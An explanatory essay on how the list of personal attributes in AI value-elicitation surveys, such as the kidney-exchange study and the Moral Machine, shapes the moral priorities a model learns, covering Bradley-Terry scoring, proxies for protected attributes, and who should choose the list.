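# Choosing which human attributes an AI system's value elicitation may include

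## What an attribute list is and what it settles in advance

Value elicitation means asking people to judge or choose between cases to learn which moral priorities an AI system should follow. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Another example is organ transplants, where a hospital deciding which of two patients gets a kidney may want its choice to reflect what the public thinks is fair. Respondents answer questions about invented people, a statistical model summarises the answers as numbers, and a computer can then apply those numbers to people the respondents never considered.

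An attribute list is the set of facts about people that an elicitation may show and a model may weigh. Machine-learning researchers call it the feature space. It could include age, drinking habits, children, jobs, criminal records, sex and race. Somebody has to choose the list before anyone answers a question, and that choice settles some moral questions regardless of how respondents answer.

### From questions to a ranking

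A kidney exchange searches for swaps among patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor, so that as many of them as possible get a compatible kidney. Often several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, and the exchange needs a way to break the tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using public judgement to break such ties, as a proof of concept.

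Their attribute list had three entries with two values each: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and other health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patient profiles and 28 ways of pairing them. Each of 289 respondents saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney. This kind of question is called a pairwise comparison.

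The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It treats every comparison as a contest between two players. Each profile $i$ has a positive score $p_i$, and the probability that a respondent picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Two profiles with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and a profile with three times the other's score wins three quarters. Only ratios matter, so the analyst can fix one score at 1 and estimate the rest. Freedman and colleagues give a toy example with three patients and 100 respondents per pair. Patient *a* beats *b* 63 times and *c* 72 times, while *b* beats *c* 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59 wins. The fit is close but not exact because the model has only two free scores to match three percentages.

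So far each profile has a score of its own, and nothing in the model connects that score to the patient's age or drinking. The attribute-based version does. It builds the score out of a weighted sum of the profile's attributes:

$$\ln p_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_n x_{in}$$

Here $x_{ir}$ is profile $i$'s value on attribute $r$ (say, 0 for age 30 and 1 for age 70), and $\beta_r$ is the attribute's weight, which measures how much it affects the choice. The sum is the logarithm of the score $p_i$, so the attributes' effects on the score itself multiply. The kidney study also added a random error term for each profile, which lets its score differ a little from what its attributes predict. The study's results imply weights of about −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for the cancer. Being 70 therefore multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking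 by 0.132 and the cancer by 0.291.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score fitted directly | Score built from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
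| 70 | frequent | cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The published table appears to print its last column in order of the profiles' ID numbers and not of its row labels. Only on that reading do the scores multiply as the model requires.)

The two methods produce the same ranking. The healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scores 0.132 and the healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank scores 0.089, so the model predicts that about 60% of respondents would choose the younger patient (0.132/(0.132 + 0.089) ≈ 0.60). The exchange software then uses the scores to choose among sets of swaps that help the same number of people. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches in their simulations barely changed, so the scores affected who got matched almost entirely through the order of the profiles.

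### The list as a moral rule

Suppose two patients, Ruth and Daniel, are both 30, both had one drink a month, and neither has any other major health problem. Ruth has two small children and Daniel has none. Their values for the attributes on the list above are identical, so their scores are identical whatever the weights are, and the formula gives each of them exactly one half. Even if every respondent believed that a parent of small children should come first, the tie would remain, because no question let them express that belief.

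If "has dependants" is added to the list and respondents' choices give it a weight of 0.5 (an invented figure), Ruth's score becomes $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 times Daniel's, and the predicted share of respondents who would choose her rises to 62%. The change is larger in a system that works from the ranking, which now gives Ruth the kidney whenever the choice is between these two.

As with Ruth and Daniel, the system must treat any two people alike if they match on every listed attribute. This is a fairly demanding moral rule, and it comes from whoever wrote the list. Respondents choose the weights on the listed attributes, but every other attribute has a weight of zero before the survey opens.

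The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed this way of reading moral principles in the 1970s. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats a moral principle as an informational constraint that makes certain types of information "inadmissible", meaning that the judgement stays the same however that information varies. *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (Sen, 2011) gives the example of majority voting, where the outcome depends on people's votes, and their wealth, social standing and strength of preference have no direct bearing on it. An attribute list is the same kind of constraint, written as a set of columns.

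Sen's account also explains why an appeal to consistency cannot replace the list. Nearly everyone agrees that a fair procedure treats similar cases similarly. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, Sen (1986) traces this demand back to Kant and points out that its force depends on what counts as similar, which depends on which information the principle admits. Ruth and Daniel are similar cases on one list but not on another, so a promise to treat like patients alike commits a designer to very little until the list is known.

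*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) uses an example to show how much the information a theory of justice admits can affect its conclusions. A fixed amount of income has to be divided between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility (roughly, satisfaction) as the other from any given income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total utility, gives the disabled person less, because a little more income would add less to that person's utility than to the other's. Somebody who gives priority to the person with the lowest utility gives the disabled person more. Under John Rawls's Difference Principle, which compares people by their share of "primary goods" such as income, liberties and opportunities, the disability is no reason for a larger or a smaller share. Sen then supposes that the disabled person has a cheerful temperament and is as satisfied with life as anyone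 else. The claim based on low utility now disappears too, though the disability remains. No mixture of these theories takes the disability itself into account, because neither utility nor primary goods records it.

Rawls defended setting hard cases aside because he thought they can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety about people distant from us. Sen answered that a theorist who ignores disability to avoid one error may simply ensure the opposite error. The same problem arises with attribute lists, where omission often seems the cautious choice. A designer who leaves dependants off the list out of uncertainty about whether they should count has still made a decision, because the system will give dependants no weight in any choice between patients like Ruth and Daniel.

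A possible argument for a long list is that respondents can give an attribute a weight near zero through their choices, but they cannot add one that was left out. However, they may also use a listed attribute that, on reflection, they think nobody should use. Freedman and colleagues note that if their patient descriptions had included race, the algorithm might have learned to take race into account.

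A longer list also makes a survey harder to run. With $n$ two-valued attributes there are $2^n$ profiles, so three attributes make 28 pairs to compare, four make 120 and ten make 523,776. Researchers can ask about a well-chosen subset of pairs, but they still have reason to keep the list short. They have the same reason to limit the values each attribute may take. The kidney survey used only two ages, 30 and 70. It did not include patients of 45 and 55, and any system that sorted both into one band would have to treat them as the same age. An attribute that a designer drops to save respondents' time has the same zero weight as one dropped on principle, so a reader of the finished model cannot tell why it was dropped.

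No general method exists for choosing the right attributes. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the feature problem. They write about tests of moral reasoning in language models, but the point also applies to attribute lists. A system has to determine which features of a situation are morally relevant before it can apply any norm to it, and a test can cover only the features its designers anticipated.

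### Protected attributes and proxies

Some attributes raise a further difficulty because they are legally protected. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which discrimination law restricts decisions. Protected attributes are not always the ones people consider morally irrelevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that the vast majority of their respondents wanted neither race nor wealth to influence who gets a kidney, though discrimination law seldom protects wealth. Most of the same respondents thought age should count, although it is protected in many settings. Even where age is protected, the law may allow its use, depending on the country, the kind of decision and the justification.

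A proxy is a permitted attribute that carries information about a protected one. Postcodes are the standard example, since people of different races and incomes often live in different places. A proxy can also be a good reason in its own right. Almost everyone accepts time on the waiting list as a ground for priority, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that some patients have waited longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. If access to good doctors differs by race, waiting time is both a fair consideration and a proxy for race, and a designer who permits it also lets in information about race.

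### What respondents see, what enters the model, what the system uses

"We left race out" can describe three separate decisions, and a reviewer needs to know which of them the designer took.

If the questions leave out whether a patient is black, Muslim, female or poor, those facts cannot directly sway respondents' choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg liken this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy.

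The attributes in the data used to fit the model usually, but not always, match those respondents saw. A survey might show photographs and short life stories while the analyst codes only age and drinking. Race could then influence respondents' choices without having its own weight in the model. If the survey shows race openly and the model includes a weight for it, the analyst can measure how much it mattered.

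The remaining decision is what the running system may use when it ranks actual patients. A designer can include race in the questions and when fitting the model, then remove its estimated effect before the model ranks anyone, which is called neutralising. Or the organisation can keep data on race out of the ranking and use them only for checking. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think some access to such data is unavoidable, because somebody has to know patients' race to check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney. In their view, the system as a whole "cannot be totally ignorant" of the attributes that its rankings must not reflect.

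Suppose, though, that a designer keeps race out of the survey, the fitted model and the ranking, but includes district of residence in the attribute list. Respondents' choices halve the score of anyone from district 1. In that district live 80% of one racial group and 20% of another; everyone else lives in district 2, and the groups are otherwise alike. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that respondents would favour the patient from the first group 40% of the time. A system that follows the ranking, and tosses a coin when two patients tie, would favour that patient only 20% of the time, because it always chooses a district 2 patient over a district 1 patient, while respondents only tend to. These figures are invented, but such a disparity can arise even if nobody has thought about race.

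Leaving race off an attribute list stops a model from weighing race directly, but the model can still weigh whatever correlates with race, and the designer still has to find out what that is. Sen's definition allows for this, since it describes the information a principle rules out as information the principle "prevents from being directly used". Freedman and colleagues left race off their own list and acknowledge that this still left open "more subtle and hidden forms of bias".

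## Deciding who draws up the list

Freedman and colleagues kept race off their attribute list after most of the people they surveyed said it was not an acceptable reason to put one kidney patient ahead of another. Instead of surveying the public, designers can also write the list themselves, leave it to a committee of experts, or work with the people the system will affect. Legislatures rule out some attributes through discrimination law, whatever everyone else wants. Most lists combine these sources, and researchers often make important choices even when the public supplies the ideas.

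### Designers

The Moral Machine team chose its attributes without asking the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the site saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare.

The characters in each group came from a fixed set of twenty: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 scenarios. One was a random mixture, and the other twelve tested six character dimensions, two for each.

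| Dimension | Characters compared | Whom respondents tended to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets and humans | Humans (strong effect) |
| Number | A group and the same group with others added | The larger group (strong) |
| Age | Children, adults and elderly people | The younger group (strong) |
| Social status | Homeless people and executives | Executives (weaker) |
| Fitness | Large people, ordinary adults and athletes | The fitter group (weaker) |
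| Sex | Male characters and their female counterparts | Female characters (weaker) |

Three features of the situation varied at the same time: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

This design is a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several attributes across profiles to measure how each affects choices. The effect of age was 0.49, which is the gap between the younger group's probability of survival and the older group's. Because respondents had to spare one group or the other, this means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Awad and colleagues call the effects of sex, fitness and status "weaker but clear". In their chart, status has a larger effect than fitness, and fitness has a larger effect than sex. The smallest of the nine effects, a preference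 for letting the car stay on course, was 0.06.

The designers' choices affected which attributes had a number and how large it was. For most of the experiment, the age scenarios set a younger group against an older one. If half of them had instead shown two groups of the same age, age could not have influenced the choice in those scenarios, and each group would have survived half the time. The younger group's overall probability of survival would have fallen to about 0.62 and the older group's would have risen to about 0.38. This would have halved the effect without any change in people's preferences. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect the same halving for every character dimension except number.

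None of the twenty characters has a stated race or nationality. In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, Lazar and Klein (2018) think the team was right to omit both, because a survey should not pander to every prejudice. But they find it troubling that respondents preferred executives to homeless people and fit people to obese ones. If the risk of collecting prejudice justifies leaving out race, it seems to justify leaving out homelessness too.

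A journalist raised a similar question with Edmond Awad, one of the project's developers, at a seminar for science journalists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to KSJ (2017), the university's Knight Science Journalism programme, the journalist asked what would stop people from adding race once gender and social status were included. Awad replied that two psychologists and two anthropologists on the team had chosen the attributes because earlier psychological studies of decision-making had used them. Reusing those attributes is a sensible way to make results comparable with earlier research, but it has little bearing on whether a car should weigh them. It also doesn't explain why race is missing, since psychologists have studied racial prejudice for decades.

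The team made a more revealing choice in the supplement, where it sorted some of the characters into three levels of "social value". The homeless person and the criminal were at the bottom, an ordinary man and woman in the middle, and executives, doctors and the pregnant woman at the top. In a footnote, the team explains that the term refers to widespread perceptions and writes, "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". It adds that it does not suggest self-driving cars should discriminate on any of the site's classifications. The status effect reported in the main article is based only on homeless people and executives, although including the other characters gave a similar result.

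Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that such a disclaimer cannot make the list neutral. A respondent who must choose between two barely described people will look for any difference, and a site that mentions only their fitness, homelessness or profession suggests that these things matter. Jaques also objects to the categories themselves. "Criminal" covers both someone convicted of using marijuana and a mass murderer, and it is hard to see why any businessperson should rank above every teacher.

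In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team point out that every scenario varied at least two moral dimensions, so a respondent who thought status irrelevant could decide by another, such as who was in the car. Had millions of people done this, the status effect would have vanished. This is a fair answer to the claim that the site forced people to use status, but respondents still had no way to say outright that it should not count. When some of them could later set a slider for each dimension, they preferred to treat people of high and low status equally. The team's list had therefore produced a weight for status that the respondents would probably not want a car to use.

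Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the list. Researchers who want to detect prejudice have to show respondents the attributes that might trigger it, and on that view homelessness belonged in the experiment and race could have been included too. A list for value elicitation has a different purpose, because its weights will guide a system. The Moral Machine's purpose was somewhere between the two. Awad told the seminar that the study was meant to begin a discussion, while the published article suggests that the three strongest preferences, including the one for sparing the young, might be "essential building blocks for machine ethics".

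Designers can do better than this by stating a rule for what the list may include. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a measure of ill health that Christopher Murray and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. It adds the years people lose through early death to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity. Its designers held that age and sex were the only personal characteristics that should affect the calculation, so a death at 40 counts the same whether the person was rich or poor. The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected that this restriction hides how the burden of an illness depends partly on people's circumstances, such as their income and the help available to them. Their objection resembles Sen's complaint about theories that take no account of disability. The two characteristics the DALY includes are also protected attributes in many legal systems.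 Readers can dispute the DALY's rule because its designers stated it, whereas critics of the Moral Machine have to work out for themselves why it included homelessness but not race.

### The public

Freedman and colleagues asked the public to propose the attributes. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a country developing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The team left the question open-ended to keep its own views out of the answers.

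Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team then discarded attributes that the US allocation algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept the categories that more people wanted to include than exclude.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share of mentions in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Health behaviour (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% |
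| General health | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future (life expectancy and quality of life) | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The middle columns show the published counts, and the shares are calculated from them. The team kept the first three categories because favourable mentions dropped sharply after the third, from 44 to 18.

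That cut favours attributes that come easily to mind. Expected future had the same share of favourable mentions as age (8 out of 9, compared with 80 out of 90), and nobody who mentioned attitude opposed it. Shares based on so few answers are weak evidence of support, but people who didn't mention an attribute weren't necessarily against including it. Freedman and colleagues make this point about criminal record, which nine people wanted to include. They think perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked directly, but that few thought of it because it has no clear connection with health.

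Dependants, the consideration that separates Ruth from Daniel, narrowly missed the cutoff. Eighteen people had volunteered it and only five had rejected it, but the 289 respondents in the next stage never saw it.

Age was the most popular category, but the instructions had given it as an example of an attribute that the policy might consider. The researchers wanted to steer people towards specific facts about individual patients, and they chose age because it was a common answer in informal trials and already played some part in US kidney policy. They acknowledge that the example probably made people more likely to name it. Age would have fallen behind dependants only if the example had prompted more than 62 of its 80 mentions, so it would probably have made the list anyway. Still, a reviewer cannot tell how many people would have named age unprompted. This matters more than it would for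 most attributes because age is protected in many settings and later received the largest weight in the model. Each person could also name only four attributes, and without the example some might have named a different one instead of age.

The public's categories were also too broad to put in a patient profile, so the researchers chose a specific example of each. They used alcohol consumption for "health behaviour", though they could have used diet or drug use, and skin cancer in remission for "general health". Respondents who blame heavy drinkers for kidney disease might have been more lenient about a poor diet, so the weight in the finished model applies to the researchers' example and may not fit the whole category.

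Even so, the first stage has an advantage over the Moral Machine. Jaques argues that an algorithm is a policy, and that people who judge one emergency at a time do not see what happens when the same rule applies everywhere. If every self-driving car spared the young at the expense of the old, an elderly person could hardly risk walking across a supermarket car park. Freedman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking which attributes a national policy should use before asking anyone to choose between two patients.

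The team also ran 20 simulations of a kidney exchange, each covering five years, and showed that the list affected who was matched. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs in every group. A version that used the public's priorities only to break ties matched about the same proportion overall, but it matched 30-year-old light drinkers who had no other major illness nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers whose cancer was in remission. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O or the donor has type AB.

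One reason to ask the public is legitimacy. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people who pay for public hospitals have some right to have those hospitals reflect their values, and that a hospital that ignores those values may lose their support. Respondents can also think of things that researchers miss, as some did in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys. But the public can be misinformed or prejudiced, and a majority can favour including an attribute that mainly harms a minority. Jaques notes that constitutions protect minorities from majority preferences for this reason. Survey respondents may also not represent the general population. Freedman and colleagues concede this about workers on Mechanical Turk, and the much larger Moral Machine sample was about 70% male because its respondents were self-selected.

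### Experts

Committees already make many of these decisions. According to Freedman and colleagues, most working kidney exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and a committee often sets the formula in an opaque, ad hoc way. In the US formula they describe, the weight depended on which hospital had registered the patient and donor, and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. A proposed revision would have added a blood test result that affects how hard it is to find a match. It would also have counted whether the pair had been in a failed exchange, in which the donor gives a kidney but the patient never receives one.

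An online survey of the public would probably miss most of these. Few people outside transplant medicine know that an exchange can fail halfway and leave a patient without a kidney. Experts can also correct factual mistakes. A respondent who gives a patient lower priority because of skin cancer in remission may be badly wrong about the prognosis, and Freedman and colleagues think that whoever sets the priorities should have medical advice on such points.

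The argument for giving priority to people who have donated an organ concerns gratitude or fairness, and the medical facts are simple. Freedman and colleagues similarly observe that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much a patient's small children should matter. A committee of surgeons can say whether an attribute predicts the success of a transplant, but it has no special authority on whether parents should come first.

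The US organ network has since sought outside views on priorities while keeping control of the list. When it redesigned its scoring systems for lungs and then kidneys, it invited patients, professionals and other members of the transplant community to compare pairs of attributes that its committees had already chosen.

This arrangement lets the committees make sure that hospitals record every attribute reliably and that none is plainly unlawful, and it gives participants a manageable task. But it allows the network to describe the priorities as the community's when the community chose only among options the committees had approved. The exercise would be easier to judge if the committees also published the attributes they rejected, with their reasons.

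Experts and the public sometimes disagree about whether an attribute belongs on the list. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, but the Moral Machine's respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) say that policy experts should settle such questions, rather than a referendum, but that the experts should know what the public thinks. Experts who cannot agree might use public opinion to break the tie, and those who reject a popular view can prepare to explain why.

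The German case also shows why a body that intends to exclude an attribute might want to ask people about it. If the Moral Machine had followed the commission's rule and left age out of its scenarios, nobody would have learned how strongly people disagreed with the rule. A designer can ask about age in a separate survey and still keep it out of the system. Somebody may later treat the answers as permission to use age, so the designer should announce the restriction before collecting answers.

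### The people a system affects

In a kidney exchange, the affected parties are mainly patients and donors, who know things that surgeons and survey respondents probably don't. A patient on dialysis may be able to explain why two people with the same test results face very different lives while they wait. Patients and donors also bear the consequences of a bad list, which gives them a claim to be heard that a paid survey respondent does not have.

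Patients who help draw up the list also have something to gain from it. A 70-year-old has a reason to keep age off the list, and a patient with three children has a reason to put dependants on it. Self-interest does not make their arguments wrong, but it means the list will depend on who takes part. If a hospital recruits mainly patients who are well enough to attend meetings, the sickest will have little influence over how much urgency counts.

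One way to handle conflicting interests is to let each participant build a model of their own views, which then votes on their behalf. Researchers tried this in 2019 with a service that transports donated food, where an algorithm had to balance efficiency against fairness when matching donations with recipients. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process made them see the procedure as fairer.

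Building a model gives a participant more influence than answering a fixed set of questions, and voting stops one group from simply imposing its weights on the others. But the models can only use facts that the service records about its donations and recipients. If the service does not record how long a recipient's clients have to travel, no participant can give travel time any weight. Participants who build the models therefore draw up the list themselves only if they can also ask for new data.

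Few projects seem to go that far. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 research papers that call their approach participatory. It finds that most of the projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not give them power over the main design decisions. In value elicitation, this is roughly like asking people to weigh four attributes without letting them say that there should be a fifth.

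### Gathering widely, then pruning

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a procedure that involves several of these groups. The first step is to ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The second question is meant to identify biases that people themselves recognise as biases.

The researchers then edit the answers, clarifying vague descriptions and merging different names for the same thing. They can also add features that ethicists have proposed, since people who spend a few minutes on a survey may forget something they would consider important if reminded. This would have given expected future and criminal record a better chance of inclusion in the kidney study, where an attribute's chances depended on how many people happened to think of it. But editing gives the researchers considerable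 power, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can reintroduce bias.

Their safeguard is to show the edited list to new respondents, who say whether they agree that each feature is relevant and whether they want to add or remove any. The researchers may repeat this several times. They end up with three lists, and preliminary surveys of kidney allocation suggest what might go on each:

| List | Features |
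|---|---|
| Relevant, according to most respondents | Urgency, waiting time, chance of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant, smoking, drug and alcohol abuse |
| Irrelevant, according to most respondents | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
| Controversial | Mental health, criminal record, number of dependants |

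Some of the relevant features overlap, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest further experiments to separate them. People may care about age and exercise habits only because they care about how long a patient will live. Researchers can test this by varying life expectancy independently of age. If age then stops affecting people's choices, a designer could drop it in favour of a medical estimate of life expectancy, although the estimate would still tend to favour younger patients.

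In *AI Methods in Bioethics*, Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) add a check at a later stage. If people consistently say that race or religion should not count but their choices between patients depend on it, the researchers can remove that feature from the model, giving respondents' stated principles priority over their choices. They also suggest comparing the experts' answers with the public's, which would show a hospital where its values differ from those of the people it serves.

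This is the most complete of the procedures described here, because people say which features to exclude as well as which to include, and can correct the researchers' editing. But the researchers still have to decide how much agreement makes a feature relevant, and whether 70% of the public can outvote most of the doctors. They also have to decide whether to include the features on the controversial list. Leaving them out gives people who oppose those features everything they want. If the researchers include them, the model will weight each feature by the balance of choices, and someone who rejects a feature on principle will count as just one more respondent in the average.

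The findings on dependants show how much the method can matter. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, most people who mentioned dependants wanted them to count, but too few people mentioned them for the attribute to make the list. In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, the same attribute was controversial. One group of researchers therefore has evidence that could support including dependants, omitting them as unimportant or treating them as a matter of dispute. Surveying more people would make each finding more precise, but a hospital would still have to choose which one to act on.

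Lazar and Klein argue that this kind of moral disagreement calls for democratic participation, in which people debate a question and justify their positions to one another. Surveys cannot show why respondents prefer what they do, and a hospital may need those reasons to defend its list to a patient who loses out. A citizens' panel could hear from surgeons, patients and people who object to ranking parents above others, then recommend, with reasons, whether dependants should count. A panel would be slower and more expensive than the kidney study's survey, which took its 100 participants nine minutes on average, and its recommendation would still depend on who chose the panel. It may be worth the time and money for the few attributes still disputed after a broad survey, especially since a hospital might use the resulting list for years.

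## Asking people whether an attribute should count

Whoever draws up the list of attributes will probably want to know which ones the public thinks should count, but people's choices between patients are a poor guide to this. Suppose a survey describes a man and a woman who are alike in every other way and asks which should get a kidney. A respondent who thinks sex is irrelevant still has to choose someone, and may choose the woman out of politeness or habit. If most respondents lean the same way, a model fitted to their choices will give sex a large weight, even if they would all object to a hospital considering sex.

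### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people answer questions about self-driving cars differently when they can choose equal treatment. They divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain at random into two groups. The first group (1,129 people) had to say which of two kinds of people, such as men or women, a car should kill to save the other. The second group (1,223 people) could also answer that the car should treat both equally. Each question concerned a single feature.

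In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group asked for equal treatment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group's answers imply a weight of about 1.96 for being female (the logarithm of 0.877/0.123), nearly as large as the weight of heavy drinking in the kidney survey. A designer who saw only the first group's answers would think the public wanted a person's sex to count heavily.

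Bigman and Gray's figures can be used to test the Moral Machine team's defence that respondents could ignore an attribute they thought irrelevant. If the 97.9% who wanted equality had split evenly when they had to choose, at most 51% of the first group would have saved women. The actual figure was far higher, so many people who would have preferred to ignore sex must have used it to break the tie. Sex was the only difference they were given, whereas a Moral Machine respondent could decide by whether the car had to swerve. The defence is therefore stronger for the Moral Machine than for a survey in which two patients differ in only one way.

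The evidence is also better for age than for sex. People who ignore age add nothing to its effect, so the Moral Machine's effect of 0.49 means that age influenced at least 49% of respondents. But 77.3% of Bigman and Gray's second group wanted cars to treat young and old equally. If the same share of Moral Machine respondents had ignored age, its effect could not have exceeded 0.23. Either the two samples held different views, or many people who ask for equality still spare the child when shown a crash.

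Small effects are harder to interpret. An effect of 0.10 for sex could mean that 10% of respondents always spare women and the rest ignore sex, or that every respondent spares women 55% of the time. The weight is the same either way, but in the first case 90% of respondents may want sex excluded.

Awad and colleagues also objected to the wording. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested that fewer people would have chosen the third answer if it had stated that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third answer stated that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It fell to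 61.1% for age, but was still 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status.

People may also choose an equality option because it sounds decent. This would be a serious problem in a study of prejudice, but it matters less here. Someone might instinctively save a woman over a man and still think a public rule should not favor women. If so, the equality option is their honest answer to a question about the rule.

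In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars that followed different rules. The first considered only the situation, such as how many people would die, and the second also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who objected to just one of the personal features had a reason to reject the second car.

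On the Moral Machine's sliders, the 585,531 users preferred to treat people equally regardless of sex, fitness and status, but favoured the young. Each slider started at the position implied by the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Even so, the two teams' results agree on sex, fitness and status, but disagree on age.

### Deciding what equal treatment means

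Telling a car to treat people equally does not settle what it should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that impartiality better describes what people want. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial with respect to a certain kind of consideration if that consideration does not influence it. Impartiality about sex therefore rules out deciding by sex but leaves open how to decide instead. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it might choose at random, alternate from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. All three rules ignore sex, but always staying on course does not give the two people an equal chance, since it kills whoever is in the way.

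Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about nine dilemmas, each of which offered an impartial rule as the third answer: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. About 90% chose the impartial answer when the victims differed in sex, 74% when one was a doctor and the other homeless, and 41% when one was a child and the other elderly. The share also varied with the rule. It was 76% for staying on course, 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

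The sample was small, and Bigman worked on both projects, so this is not an independent check. Across three wordings of the option, support for ignoring sex was 98%, 93% and 90%, while support for ignoring age was 77%, 61% and 41%. A designer can still be fairly confident that people like these respondents don't want a car to consider sex, but the majority view on age can change with the wording.

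A looser notion of impartiality would let morally relevant differences influence the decision, so preferring a doctor to a criminal might count as impartial on the grounds that doctors do more for society. Paulo and colleagues point out that somebody would then have to decide which differences are relevant. Choosing which attributes to include requires the same decision, so asking people whether they want "fair" or "impartial" treatment doesn't settle which attributes should count.

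A hospital can't default to staying on course as a car can, so its equality option needs a different rule. It could offer the kidney to whoever has waited longer, although waiting time can itself be a proxy for other attributes, or it could toss a coin, which is simpler.

### Letting respondents toss a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tried the coin toss in 15 questions about kidney patients described by their age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 62 people could choose to toss a coin, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

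| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Coin not allowed | 751 | 149 | n/a |

People who could toss a coin did so in 30% of their answers. If they tossed because they thought the two patients exactly equal, each toss should count as half a vote for each patient, which gives the more popular patient 77%. Leaving out the tosses gives 89%. Neither figure matches the 83% that patient got in the group without a coin. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to toss a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had no coin. They seem to have leaned toward that patient but preferred not to act on it.

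McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When respondents had to choose a patient, they overwhelmingly favoured the one who drank less, but most preferred a coin toss when that was an option. Without that option, the survey results would make one extra drink a week look like a good reason to refuse someone a kidney.

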